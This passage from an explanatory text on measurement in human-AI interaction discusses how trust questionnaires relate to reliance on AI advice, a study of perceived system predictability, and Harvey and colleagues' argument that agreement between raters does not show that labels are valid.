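| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.35 between trust scores and following the advice is useful but far from a reliable prediction. If half of the 146 people followed the advice, a randomly chosen person who followed it would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

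Kopka and colleagues conclude that their specific scale is more closely related to reliance than general scales. The gap between 0.35 and 0.07 is convincing, but the gap between 0.35 and 0.24 could be due to chance. A test that allows for the correlation between the two questionnaires gives a p-value of about 0.09, assuming this correlation was the same for the 146 people as for the whole sample. The comparison also uses a single correlation for the older questionnaire, although Scharowski and colleagues recommend giving it two scores.

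Participants filled in the trust scale after deciding whether to follow the advice. Trust may have led them to follow it, but those who followed it may also have reported more trust to be consistent with their choice. A test of whether trust predicts behaviour would measure trust before participants make the decision.

Self-reports and behaviour can also respond to different changes in a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item scale of how predictable a system seems. They showed 200 people examples from a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, asked them to predict its output for new sentences, and then gave them the scale. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the program, and others used a version with random noise added.

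Explanations changed how predictable participants rated the program but had no detectable effect on how often they predicted its output correctly. Noise made their predictions worse but did not detectably lower their ratings. The study had only 25 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, developers who relied on the ratings alone might have concluded that explanations helped people understand the program and that noise did no harm.

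The ratings did help to predict who would be correct, but participants who trusted the program more predicted its output less well. Half of the twenty examples contained a wrong label, so participants with high trust may have overlooked the errors. Schuff and colleagues argue from this that a questionnaire should ask about the specific judgement of interest, since trust can't stand in for predictability.

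A trust questionnaire can be valid even if its scores correlate weakly with behaviour. People rely on systems they don't trust when an employer requires it, and they check the work of systems they do trust when a mistake would have serious consequences. A single decision is also a noisy measure of behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues argue that studies that measure only reliance do not measure trust at all. On that view, researchers need a questionnaire to show that users trust an assistant and records of what users do to show that they rely on it.

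The developers could measure trust at the end of the first week and record, during the second, how often each user sends a draft without opening it for editing. With sixty users, a correlation of 0.35 would have a confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.55, which would show a relationship but leave its strength uncertain. The developers should analyse good and faulty drafts separately, because users who send everything unchanged may trust too much, while those who correct only the faulty drafts have well-placed trust.

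### Agreement between raters is not validity

Ratings of the assistant's texts raise the same questions as users' answers. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that teams treat agreement between raters as evidence that labels are correct, when it is only evidence of reliability, since raters can all make the same mistake.

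One interviewee described a project in which raising agreement made the measure worse. The team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and coders found it hard to decide how to count remarks that interruptions had split across several sentences. Coding longer passages improved agreement, but a passage that mentioned a woman's sexual behaviour three times now counted only once. The data therefore lost information about repetition, which may make a remark more influential with jurors.

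The kinds of validity evidence for questionnaires also apply to labels, but teams rarely collect them systematically:

- **Content.** One interviewee had people who knew the relevant theory rate each code for clarity and fit with the theory. Critics have pointed out that crowdsourced labelling tasks often lack a clear definition of the concept.
- **Convergent.** Comparing labels with those from another project requires both projects to define what they labelled. A review of datasets on negation in language, which Harvey and colleagues cite, found no guidelines at all for a third of them.
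- **Discriminant.** No interviewee reported such a check. In an earlier study of language-understanding datasets, a model could tell from the examples which person had written them, so the data contained individual habits as well as the intended content.
- **Predictive.** Teams often accept labels if a model trained on them performs well. In one project, raters labelled people's emotions from moment to moment, but the team judged the labels by whether a model could tell if someone was generally sad, which is a different construct.

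Eight of the ten interviewees had also looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right. This checks face validity and can catch obvious mistakes, but the interviewees did not document or publish the results.

Many teams would say they lack the resources to measure more than agreement between raters. Seven interviewees said that limits such as time and money kept them from regularly using experts. Teams also can't check every label against a known correct answer, because if they already had those answers, they wouldn't pay for labels. Agreement requires only a second rater, and reviewers expect to see it. Interviewees continued to aim for high agreement even when they thought other evidence would be better.

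Harvey and colleagues answer that much of the evidence already exists or is easy to collect. Teams can define the concept before they start, publish the informal checks they already make, and state in advance what the labels should predict. They can also let raters mark a text as impossible to judge, which helps show whether the text or the instructions contain too little information.

The developers could also check labels without a correct answer for every text, by having two editors label a random sample of 100 texts for factual errors. At three minutes per text, this would take each editor five hours. If the ordinary raters match the editors' agreed label on 85 texts, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 77% to 91%. The sample has to be random because, as two interviewees warned, reference labels that don't represent the material will miss the same problems every time.

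That approach works less well for a quality such as friendliness, on which editors have no special authority. The developers could instead ask the emails' recipients how friendly the emails seem, and compare their answers with the raters' scores. They could also add a neutral sentence to some emails. If the longer versions score higher for friendliness, the raters are partly rewarding length.

The argument against relying on agreement is strong because it follows from the definition of reliability. The practical advice has less support because all ten interviewees were researchers in North America, half of them with experience in law, and Harvey and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow the advice produce better labels.
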